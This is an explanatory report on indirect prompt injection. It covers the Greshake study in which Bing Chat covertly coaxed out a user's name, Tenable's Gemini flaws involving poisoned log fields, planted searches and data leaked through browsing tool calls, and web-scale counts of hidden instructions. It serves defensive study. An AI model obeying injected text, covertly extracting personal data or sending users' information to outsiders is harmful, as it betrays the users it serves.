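# Prompt injection through web pages, personal data and logs in products built on language models

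## How data a model reads can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It occurs when a model follows instructions in text that its user only wanted it to process. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence addressed to AI systems, and the model acts on that sentence instead of summarising it. The weakness matters more as models handle more of other people's text. Companies now sell assistants that browse the web, search a user's mail and history, and explain the log entries that computers record as they run. These are all LLM-integrated products, in which a language model reads data and answers or acts on a user's behalf.

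OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used rankings of software flaws, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks to LLM applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking is based more on expert judgment than on recorded damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP says few clear cases reach public databases because companies work hard to fight injection. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if the attacks were rare.

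### From request to answer

Take an invented shopping assistant. A user asks it to recommend one of three electric kettles, and the product handles the request roughly like this:

1. The developer's program opens with instructions that the user never sees. They might set a tone, ask for fair comparisons, and describe the tools on offer. A tool is a function the model can call, such as fetching a page or placing an order.
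2. The program adds the user's request underneath.
3. The model produces text. If that text has the form of a tool call (fetch the page for the first kettle), the program carries out the call.
4. The program pastes the result, here the text of the product page, onto the end of what it already has and runs the model again.
5. The loop continues until the model produces an answer, which the program shows to the user.

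The context is all the text the model receives at a given moment, made up of the developer instructions, the request and the retrieved data. An agent is a model that takes several steps towards a goal by calling tools. Some products also have persistent memory, meaning they save facts, preferences or rules and load them into the context of later conversations.

Products describe tools to the model in prose. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, built a test application that could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. They described each function in an opening prompt and asked the model to check whether a request needed any of them. Many products now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools,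 each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs, and any product that supports the protocol can load the list. Developers don't have to write a separate connection for every service, but the protocol also lets outsiders who run servers add text to the model's context. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, and that an agent cannot tell such a server from a legitimate one.

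Software cuts all the text in the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next. Chat systems put special markers in front of the developer's instructions, the user's turns and the results of tools, and training makes a model more likely to obey what follows some markers than what follows others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and a well-placed sentence can sometimes outweigh the effect of this training. In the basic design, nothing checks which sentence in the context prompted the model to call a tool.

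Unlike the model, the program around it fetched the kettle page itself, so it could keep a record of where the text came from and who could have written it, which security engineers call provenance. But once the text is in the context, this record doesn't control how the model treats it, because a label reading "untrusted" is just more text for the model to take into account.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes the weakness as a mistaken assumption by developers, who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and then treat the response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the flaw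 to placing instructions and data in a single natural-language context with no reliable way to keep them distinct.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the product. For example, someone types text into a customer-service chatbot to make it ignore the developer's instructions, perhaps so that it will reveal them or help with homework for free, which mostly harms the developer.

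In indirect prompt injection, a third party places text in data that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The user has done nothing unusual and is often the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate has put hidden text in their CV instructing the model to approve the application. The candidate has given the recruiter's system an instruction without having an account on it.

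Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. Injection is defined by who wrote the instruction, not by what it asks for, so an injected request may be one that would be acceptable from the user, such as recommending a kettle or approving a CV. Makers don't train models to refuse such requests, so refusal training alone gives little protection when they are injected.

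Sources differ on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection, so older documents need careful reading. OWASP's *LLM01*, an earlier entry on prompt injection, gives "jailbreaking" as another name for the direct form. The software developer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking. An attacker can combine the two. Greshake and colleagues found that Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but the same sort of text worked when it arrived inside a web page.

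### The study that introduced the indirect form

Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In February of that year, just as Microsoft and others were adding language models to search engines and office software, Greshake and colleagues argued that once a product retrieves outside text, anyone who can write that text can affect the model remotely. They called this indirect prompt injection.

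Their evidence came mainly from a test application and from Bing Chat, a live commercial product. The test application ran on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with prepared web pages and emails, and could not reach real systems. For Bing Chat, they used an Edge browser feature that let it read whatever page the user had open, and they put their instructions in parts of the page that a browser does not display. In one session, the instructions were to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, and they did not specify how. The researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then turned to the user's plans and occupation, learned that the user was a journalist, asked about pen names, and eventually offered a link with the name encoded in it.

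In most cases the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the conversation. In the test application, the researchers also had the model save part of the injected text to its notes, and the text took effect again in a new session when the user asked about the previous conversation. In another demonstration, an email assistant forwarded the injected text to people in the address book.

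The paper demonstrates what could happen but does not measure how often it would. The products it tested have changed a great deal since, so its description of the problem is now more useful than its specific results. Later studies still use its name for the attack.

### What older injection flaws do and do not explain

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query most databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor enters as a surname into an SQL command. A visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead can change what the command does, and may read or alter the whole database. As with the recruiter's CVs, an outsider supplies data and a machine treats it as an instruction.

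The cure does not carry over. A developer prevents SQL injection with a parameterised query, which is a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it puts the visitor's text in the gap as a value to compare with other values, so nothing the visitor types can alter that structure. Language models have no equivalent so far. A developer can reserve a gap in the prompt for the web page, but the model has to read the page to summarise it, and it does so by the same process it uses to read the instructions.

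Users often want the data to affect what the model does, which creates a further difficulty that better prompt engineering would not remove. A person who asks an assistant to follow the recipe on a page, or to do what a colleague's email asks, is inviting it to take instructions from retrieved text. The assistant then has to distinguish reasonable requests in that text from unreasonable ones, a problem that doesn't arise when a database stores a surname.

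Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a closer match in one respect, because its victim is usually a bystander. An attacker gets a script into a page on somebody else's website, and the script runs in a visitor's browser with that website's privileges. This bypasses the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading or controlling another. In stored XSS, the attacker submits the script in a comment, for example, and the site saves it and serves it to everyone who opens the page. In reflected XSS, the attacker puts the script in a link, and the site copies that part of the link into the page it returns, so the script reaches only people who follow the link.

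Indirect injection has rough counterparts to stored and reflected cross-site scripting. Malicious text in a product review or an assistant's persistent memory is like a stored script, since it stays there until a model reads it. A link that fills in an assistant's question box when somebody clicks on it is more like a reflected script. The distinction helps in judging exposure, because stored text can reach many people without further effort from the attacker, whereas each person has to be persuaded to click a link.

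A website can prevent most XSS by escaping, which means replacing the few characters that begin a script with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. This remedy doesn't carry over to prompt injection either, because no particular characters mark an English sentence as an instruction. According to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), XSS depends on the syntax of the injected code, while prompt injection depends on how the model interprets the meaning of a sentence in its context. David C concludes that blocking known bad phrases is a poor defence, because an attacker can endlessly reword a request.

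A browser runs an injected script every time, exactly as the attacker wrote it, but a model may follow an injected sentence one time and ignore it the next. When the model does follow it, it may fill in steps that the attacker never specified, as Bing Chat did with the journalist. Prompt injection is therefore less dependable for the attacker than XSS, but it also takes less work.

Singh and colleagues still place prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection and XSS. So does the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Its entry for prompt injection (CWE-1427) concerns the "improper neutralization" of input to prompts. This classification is a reasonable account of how the injected text gets in, but it is a misleading guide to repair because it implies that a neutralising step exists and that a competent developer would have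 remembered to include it.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that they can fix a language model. He therefore advises them to limit the harm a misled model can do and to avoid LLMs where the remaining risk is unacceptable. His argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. He says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

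### Entry route, compliance, exit route

For an injection to work, the attacker's text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, and the result has to affect something. For example, a kettle maker might add a sentence to its product page, in white letters on a white background, asking AI shopping assistants to rank its kettle first and leave out any complaints about the lid.

The entry route is the path by which outside text reaches the model's context. In this example, it is the assistant's page-fetching tool, which typically extracts all of a page's text, including text coloured so that the shopper can't see it. Outside text can also arrive in an email that the assistant reads, or in a passage that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat without noticing everything it contains. Researchers showed with Google's Gemini in 2025 that log entries and search histories can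 also be entry routes.

The model may then comply and rank the kettle first, or it may treat the sentence as odd advertising and carry on, or point it out to the shopper. The outcome can depend on the model, the wording, and everything else in the context.

The exit route is the path by which private data leaves the product or an unwanted action takes effect outside it. Here it is the answer on the screen. The assistant recommends the kettle with the bad lid and the shopper buys it, though no password has leaked and no tool has done anything unusual. Greshake and colleagues listed undisclosed advertising of this kind among the possible harms, along with false summaries and the hiding of sources. The same sentence could have had worse effects if the assistant had more tools. An assistant that can place orders might have bought the kettle, and one that can read the shopper's mail and open web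 addresses could send private information to a stranger.

An injected instruction causes harm only if it reaches the model, the model follows it, and the model has the access needed to do the harm, so blocking any of these steps prevents it. An injection filter is a separate classifier that scans text for injected instructions before or after the model handles it. Training aims to stop the model from following such instructions. Least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the access its task requires, limits what the model can do if it follows one.

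Researchers usually measure compliance with the attack success rate, the share of test trials in which the model follows the injected instruction. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injected instructions, and the rate peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. This rate doesn't measure how likely a user is to ask about the page, or whether the product gives an attacker a useful way to get data out. It also describes a single attempt. If attempts succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a rate of 1% would give an attacker about a 63% chance over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a model that ignores an instruction once will often ignore it again. Still, an attacker who writes a product page that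 thousands of shoppers' assistants read gets many attempts with no extra effort.

The attacker can be anyone able to put text where the model will read it, such as a website owner, a seller with a listing, a stranger who sends an email, or a visitor who leaves a comment. The attacker controls the wording and, within limits, where the text appears. They do not control the developer's instructions, the user's question, the choice of model, or which other pages are in the context, and they cannot be sure that any assistant will retrieve their text.

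These limits can make an attack much less effective. Greshake and colleagues tried to influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, through a comment in a software package. The attack worked in small examples but lost much of its effect inside larger applications. Copilot selected snippets for its context by rules that the researchers could not see. David C expects that attackers will often have to refine their text through failed attempts, so he advises developers to log failed tool calls. But an attacker can do some of this refining where the victim cannot see it. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat on unpublished pages stored on their own computers, and a kettle maker with an ordinary account on the shopping assistant could test its text in much the same way.

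## Three flaws found in Google's Gemini in 2025

On 30 September 2025 the security company Tenable published *The Trifecta* (2025), an account of three flaws in Gemini, Google's name for its language models and the assistants it builds on them. The flaws were in a tool that explains log entries, a chatbot that reads its user's search history, and a tool that fetches web pages. The researchers attacked only mock victims, and Google had fixed all three flaws before publication.

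Tenable sells products that help companies find and manage security weaknesses, including those in AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in making such weaknesses sound alarming. But there is little doubt that the flaws existed, since Google acknowledged each report, paid Tenable a bounty for it and changed the product in response.

### Getting text in and getting data out

The researchers divided an attack into infiltration (getting a malicious instruction to Gemini) and exfiltration (getting private data out). Google had already done a lot to close routes for exfiltration, partly because its earlier chatbot, Bard, had a well-known one.

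Chatbots often write replies in Markdown, a simple notation that an app converts into headings, links and images. To show an image, the app requests it from a server, and the model can put any text in the image's address. In 2023 Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* showed that Bard displayed images this way. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes an attack in which instructions in a shared Google document told Bard to put data from the conversation into an image address. The user's browser then sent the data when it loaded the image, without the user clicking anything. Google said it had fixed the problem.

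By the time of Tenable's research, Gemini no longer displayed such images. It sent links through a google.com address, cut off some suspicious replies, and sometimes refused to answer when it detected an injection. Google's post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) adds that Gemini removed links to sites that Google lists as dangerous and asked users to confirm certain risky actions.

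Most of these measures concern what appears on the user's screen. The researchers wanted to know whether a tool could send data out without relying on the displayed response, and whether they could get instructions to Gemini without persuading anyone to paste in a prompt or summarise a malicious page.

### Log entries that any visitor could write

Gemini Cloud Assist helps customers who rent computing from Google Cloud to run their systems, including by explaining log entries. A web service typically logs every request it receives, including the User-Agent field, in which a browser gives its name and version. The visitor's software fills in this field, so a visitor can put almost any text there. A stranger may therefore have written part of a log entry that looks like a record made by the company's own machines.

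Tenable's researchers set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that runs when someone sends it a request. They sent the function a request with instructions in the User-Agent field, and Google's logging service stored the text as usual. Playing the victim, they asked Gemini to explain the log entry. Gemini's summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link (a link to a fake page that collects passwords).

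According to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*, when a user presses "Explain this log entry", the logging service sends the entry's text to Gemini with a request to summarise it. Any text an attacker has put in the entry therefore arrives in the same context as the request. The attack could also start when a user asked Cloud Assist why an app was failing for some people, because Cloud Assist might look up the poisoned entry on its own.

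The victim had little chance of noticing the attack. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), the planted text was hidden unless the user expanded a section of additional details. Someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading the raw log has little reason to expand it. The link also appeared inside Google's own console, where an engineer would probably trust it more than a link in an unexpected email.

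Tenable rated the flaw medium severity and reported it on 19 December 2024. Google's fix, in place by 5 March 2025, stopped log summaries from showing clickable links. This removes the link that the demonstration relied on, but it doesn't keep strangers' text out of the logs or stop Gemini from following instructions in it. A summary without links could still misstate the cause of a fault, a risk that later studies of log assistants examined.

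### Searches the user never made

On 13 March 2025 Google launched an experimental version of Gemini that could draw on a person's past Google searches. Citron (2025), in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps*, suggested using it to choose a holiday or a new hobby. Users had to select the feature from a menu and give permission. Gemini then used their search history when it determined that this would improve an answer. Gemini also had a persistent memory, called saved information, where people kept details such as dietary restrictions or a partner's name.

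Tenable's researchers found a way to add searches to a person's Google search history, which ought to contain only what its owner typed. A Google search is a web address with the search words in it, and any website can send a visitor's browser to an address. The same-origin policy stops the site from reading the results page but not from opening it. The researchers built a web page with a script that made a visitor's browser start searches in wording they had chosen, and Google saved these searches in the visitor's history among the genuine ones.

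Gemini later read the planted searches as part of the user's history and could not distinguish them from the rest. Together they formed an instruction to answer an ordinary greeting with a link whose address contained the user's saved information. In the test, Gemini produced the link. If the victim had clicked it, the data would have gone to the attacker's server.

It is a little surprising that this worked, given Google's existing protections for links. Tenable doesn't explain why they failed. Its log demonstration also ended in a working link, so the protections were evidently less complete across Google's products than the general description of them suggests.

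Gemini did not process searches that were too long or contained certain characters, and an active user's genuine searches could crowd out the planted ones. The researchers got around both problems, but a real attacker would also have needed a victim who had turned on the feature, visited the malicious page, later used Gemini in a way that drew on their search history, and clicked. Tenable writes that its two entry routes required "almost no social engineering", meaning very little deception of the victim. That is fair for the logs, where the attacker never has to contact anyone, but less so for the search history.

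The planted searches stayed in the history after the visit. The victim might have opened the malicious page on one day and received the link on another, with nothing to connect the two. Later research on saved memories deals with the same delay.

Tenable reported this flaw on 4 April, about three weeks after the launch, and again rated it medium. Google took longer to repair it than it had with the logs. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) records that Google was still working on a fix on 10 July and asked for more time before publication, so Tenable delayed publication until 25 July. Google rolled back the vulnerable model and continued to strengthen the personalisation features. Tenable does not report whether Google also stopped websites from adding searches to a visitor's history.

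### A page request that carried data out

Gemini's browsing tool fetches web pages so that the model can summarise them. To fetch a page, the tool sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the server can record the full address. If the model writes private data into the address, fetching the page sends that data to whoever runs the server.

The researchers first told Gemini to send the user's saved information to an outside website, but this failed because Gemini treated the request as suspicious. However, Gemini can show users its reasoning, which revealed how it called its browsing tool. When they modelled their request on those calls, Gemini put the mock victim's saved information into an address and opened it, which sent the data to the researchers' server. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the reply did not need to contain a link or an image.

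Google's protections for links and images didn't apply because the program carries out the model's tool calls before it displays an answer. A check on the answer can remove a dangerous link before the user sees it, but it can't recall a request that the browsing tool has already sent. To block the request, Google needed to check the tool call before the program ran it.

Asking the user first might have helped. Google's June post gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may require confirmation. Opening a web page sends a message to an outsider, even though it changes nothing in the user's account, but asking permission for every page would soon become tiresome. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* notes that Gemini did not ask for confirmation before the data left, and criticises the tool for doing too little to check where a request was going and why. Email and other tools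 can also let data out, because they too can send messages to outsiders.

The browsing flaw only provided a way to get data out, so an attacker would still have needed a way to get the instruction to Gemini. In Tenable's written account of this test, the researchers used their own prompt, so the test is better evidence of what Gemini would do once an instruction had reached it than of an attack by a stranger. Tenable says that combining the browsing flaw with a successful injection gave it a "reliable attack path", but it doesn't give the number of trials, and there is no attack success rate to compare with those that Khodayari and colleagues measured for web pages.

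Tenable rated this flaw high, perhaps because the data could leave without a click. It reported the flaw to Google on 16 April. On 18 June, five days after publishing the post on its layered defences, Google said it had fixed the flaw. Tenable tried the attack again the next day and could no longer reproduce it. According to the one-sentence published description of the fix, Google now prevents browsing from leaking data in indirect injections. This could mean that Google restricts which addresses the tool may open, keeps saved information out of them, or detects the injected instruction earlier. Some of these measures would hold up much better than others against a new attack.

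### Cloud assets, mass targeting and the missing victims

Tenable's researchers did not report carrying out the most serious attack they described. They suggested that an attacker could plant instructions in a log entry for Gemini to list a company's publicly exposed cloud resources, or mistakes in its access settings, and put the results into a link. They wrote that this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query such information.

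Google's documentation partly supports the idea. Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist overview* lists the customer's inventory of cloud resources among the assistant's data sources, along with monitoring data and recommendations. Cloud Assist also has the same permissions as the person using it, according to Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist*. If injected text misled the assistant while an administrator with wide access was using it, the assistant would have that access too.

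But the button that Tenable used in its demonstration may not produce that result. According to Google's instructions for summarising log entries, the summary draws only on the text of the selected entry, without context from other entries or resources. This is how the feature normally works, which doesn't rule out an injected instruction triggering a query. The scenario is more plausible when a user asks a general question in the chat panel and Cloud Assist looks up both logs and resources to answer it. Even then, the administrator would have to click on the link before any data left the company.

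Some of the press coverage did not separate what the researchers demonstrated from what they only suggested. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) lists both the phishing link and the querying of sensitive cloud assets as things the planted text could trigger. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* presents the phishing link as the demonstration and the querying of assets as the researchers' suggestion.

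The possibility of mass targeting was also an inference. Tenable named ten Google Cloud services that might carry a visitor's text into the logs, and pointed out that an attacker could send the same text to every publicly reachable one without logging in. Sending the requests would take little effort, but each success would still depend on somebody asking Gemini about an affected entry and acting on the answer. Tenable does not estimate how often that would have happened.

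The press release reprinted in KBI.Media's *Tenable Exposes AI Flaws in Google Gemini* says in its headline that hackers could have stolen data from "millions", but gives no basis for the number. It is hard to judge how many people the search-history flaw exposed, because the feature was optional and, at launch, Google did not offer it to people under 18, holders of work or school accounts, or anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The browsing flaw may have exposed more people, since Tenable mentions no such restrictions on that tool.

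Databases of AI incidents can record possible harm as actual harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) classes the case as an incident in which harm had occurred. Yet according to several notes on individual articles in the same record, nobody had reported an actual theft, and one note classes the case as a hazard for that reason. Counting such records without checking whether each case had a victim could therefore overstate how often prompt injection hurts people.

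The fixes that Google described for the log and browsing flaws address how data leaves Gemini, but each new source of data that Gemini reads can give attackers another way to inject instructions. In a later post on its defences, Google acknowledged that protecting against indirect prompt injection requires continuing work. According to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), researchers at another security company, SafeBreach, found in 2026 that they could inject instructions into Gemini's voice assistant on Android through notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and Google has since patched the flaw.

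## Instructions planted in web pages: how common they are and how often models obey

Tenable's researchers wrote all the malicious text in their Gemini tests. Other people have been putting instructions for AI systems on public web pages since at least 2024. Researchers can download those pages, count the instructions, sort them by purpose and test whether models follow them.

### From web page to context

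When a browsing tool fetches a page, the server's response begins with headers, which are short labelled lines of technical information such as the file type. The body follows, usually written in HTML, the markup language of web pages. It contains the words of the page, tags that mark headings and links, and a lot of text that browsers never display, such as programmers' comments and descriptions meant for search engines. Styling rules, written in CSS, set the colour, size and position of the words and can also hide them.

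A browser turns all this into a picture of the page, but most products give the model text, so they have to convert the response before adding it to the context. Khodayari and colleagues compared four common formats:

- **Plain text:** a program strips out the tags and keeps the words.
- **HTML:** the model receives the markup too, including comments and scripts.
- **Raw response:** the model receives the headers as well as the HTML.
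- **Snapshot:** a browser loads the page, and a program produces a structured outline with clues about what is visible and what a user can click.

The format affects which invisible text reaches the model. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a small test on a system of AI agents that he runs at home. He published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, one in plain view and five that a visitor would not see. His text extractor dropped two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. It kept the other four because it collected all the page text and ignored the CSS that hid three of them. A visitor would have read that the service cost £52 a year, but the model received both that price and, a few lines further down, an instruction to say that the service was free.

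Saxton asked about the bins in three different ways. Each time, the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. A test of one page on one system can't establish how often models obey such instructions, but it shows how invisible text reaches a model.

Other kinds of document have the same weakness. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDF files, describes earlier work on the mismatch between what a document displays and what software extracts from it. A font can cause this mismatch by displaying one character where the file stores another.

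A product could leave out text that a browser wouldn't show, but it would first have to work out the page's styling, which takes more effort than stripping tags. It would also lose some legitimate content, because ordinary pages hide text in collapsed menus, answers that open with a click and labels for screen readers.

Some tools pass on only the text of a web page, but others include the HTTP headers, which can also carry planted instructions. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found that everyday tasks, such as checking whether a website was up, were enough to expose Anthropic's Claude models to headers.

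### Counting the instructions

The largest published count is by Khodayari and colleagues, who processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This came to 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). Classifying every page with a language model would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They had gathered these from research papers, news reports and demonstrations, and added variants by swapping in synonyms.

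The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped similar matches, reviewed the groups by hand and then checked doubtful cases one by one. They accepted every match in headers because they judged that such a phrase was very unlikely to be there by accident. This left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

The share of pages is therefore about 8 in every million (9,676 of 1.2 billion). This is a lower bound for the pages searched, because the method finds only text that resembles known injections. It misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, instructions inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show their instructions only to AI agents.

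The figure describes an archive, though, and people don't visit pages at random. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Some subjects, including job listings and shopping, had higher rates even among popular sites. An assistant used mainly to compare products could encounter planted instructions at a higher rate than the archive's average.

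The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. These searches retrieved only pages that matched the researchers' phrases, so the larger total can't be used to calculate a rate.

The collection is much less varied than its size suggests. The instances follow 363 templates, and 54 of those templates account for 95% of the instances. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, nearly always once per host. These hosts, half of the total, may therefore reflect one operator or one shared piece of software rather than separate decisions.

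About 70% of the instances were in parts of the response that browsers don't display, and headers alone held just over half. The rest were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions were gone, and most of the others were invisible because of their colour, size or position. Only 236 were visible. This may slightly overstate the concealment, since the test for hidden colours counted text as invisible if its contrast was below the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, and some of that text may only have been faint.

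The researchers found year-old archived copies of most of the Common Crawl pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

Andrews did a newer count for Signals Corps that covered only headers. In 217 million responses from September 2026, 7,959 sites sent a header written for AI systems. Nearly all were harmless, and most pointed to another resource, such as a guide to the site for AI readers. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and Andrews judged 22 of them to be pranks. Signals Corps sells security software for AI agents, so it has little reason to understate the number of attempts.

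### Who plants them and why

Strangers rarely planted the instructions found in the Common Crawl data, although indirect injection is usually pictured as a stranger slipping text into somebody else's website. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the instances to the sites' own operators and 17.6% to people who supplied content such as job advertisements. Comments and other user posts made up only 1.8% of the instances, but they appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts (28%).

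The researchers also inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording. The table covers all 15,387 instances, some of which have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
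| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract private data | 13 | 10 |

Most instructions in the largest group tell the model to produce nonsense. The researchers class these as offensive, which is debatable because the main targets appear to be scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. A site owner who feeds random numbers to a scraper may well consider this self-defence.

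Bot detection often relies on an instruction that only an AI system is likely to follow. For example, an employer might add a line to a job advertisement telling AI systems to use a particular phrase in any application they write. If an applicant submits an AI-written draft without reading it, the employer can recognize it by the phrase.

Promotional instructions tell the model, for example, to treat a page as the authority on its subject or to write only positive reviews. In 48 instances, they promoted a job candidate. Such instructions normally affect only conversations in which a model reads the page, unless they get into persistent memory.

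### Whether a defensive instruction is an attack

Site owners usually turn automated visitors away with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages they may fetch, but obeying it is voluntary. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), the major AI companies' crawlers generally respect such files, but agents that browse the web often do not. Many site owners therefore have a reasonable complaint, and putting an instruction in the page itself is one way to reach visitors that have ignored the file.

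A defensive instruction is technically an indirect injection. Whether it should be called an attack depends mostly on what would happen if the model obeyed. A request not to train AI on a writer's work harms no readers, but a demand that the model produce nonsense spoils the summary for a person reading through an assistant, whom the page's author might have welcomed. The author usually can't tell that reader's assistant from a scraper.

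Some defensive instructions are destructive. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a web page whose hidden text included a command to erase all the files on the machine that ran it. The page's author apparently wanted to stop AI systems from extracting the page's data. Unit 42 rates ordinary anti-scraping text as low severity but this page as critical.

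Some site owners, by contrast, write instructions that are meant to help. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google found pages with instructions for AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. They considered this benign, but noted that a similar instruction could add false information or send the user to another website. Unit 42's own article opens with a notice instructing AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow certain links. The advice is good, but an agent that obeys it is following instructions from a web page, which is what attackers want it to do.

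A product can treat all such text as information about the page and take its task only from the user, so it doesn't have to judge the author's motives. For instance, it could tell the user that the page's author objects to AI summaries. This doesn't settle whether the product should have fetched the page at all. Khodayari and colleagues see a growing need for machine-readable access rules that site owners can enforce, which would give owners less reason to use injections.

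### How often models complied

To test whether these instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones at random, each with a page on which it appeared. They had 13 models summarise every page in each of the four formats and checked the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

Models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or about 1.6%. The rate across all models varied with the format: 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for raw responses. Small models, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had the highest rate, 8% on plain text. Other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of the instructions in plain text.

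According to the researchers, HTML markup can show the model that a sentence is inside a comment or hidden by styling. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues, so the sentence looks like part of the article.

Errors explain some of the difference. HTML pages and raw responses were too long for some models, so 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the raw-response trials ended in errors, which don't show that a model resisted the instructions. However, leaving out the failed trials raises the compliance rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses. Snapshots had few errors but the same low compliance as HTML, so structure does seem to help models resist.

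The 3.9% compliance rate may understate how often models complied with instructions they actually received, because converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, along with any instructions in them. Khodayari and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 instructions survived each conversion.

The models with undisclosed sizes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, pointed out the planted text in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for the small models. But in six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious and still followed it, for example by switching to German.

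The researchers tested text they found on the web, much of it written by pranksters and annoyed site owners, so these figures don't show how often a skilled attacker would succeed. Many of the instructions were absurd and therefore easy for a model to identify as out of place. A serious attacker would write a plausible request and refine it by trial and error. The test also used a single task, and the models had no tools. A real product might do better because it has filters and other safeguards, or worse because a longer task gives injected text more chances to have an effect.

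The user's wording also matters. Andrews planted instructions in headers and ran three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models detected the headers but by default did not act on them. When the prompt asked them to do as the site directed, they complied in seven of nine runs. The sample is tiny, but people often make requests like this, such as asking an agent to install a program by following the instructions on the program's website.

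### Malicious pages

In December 2025 Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 found a scam page selling "military glasses". Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve the page. The attacker hid and disguised them in different ways, so that one might get through if a security tool caught the others. In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad review, but it acknowledges in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker.

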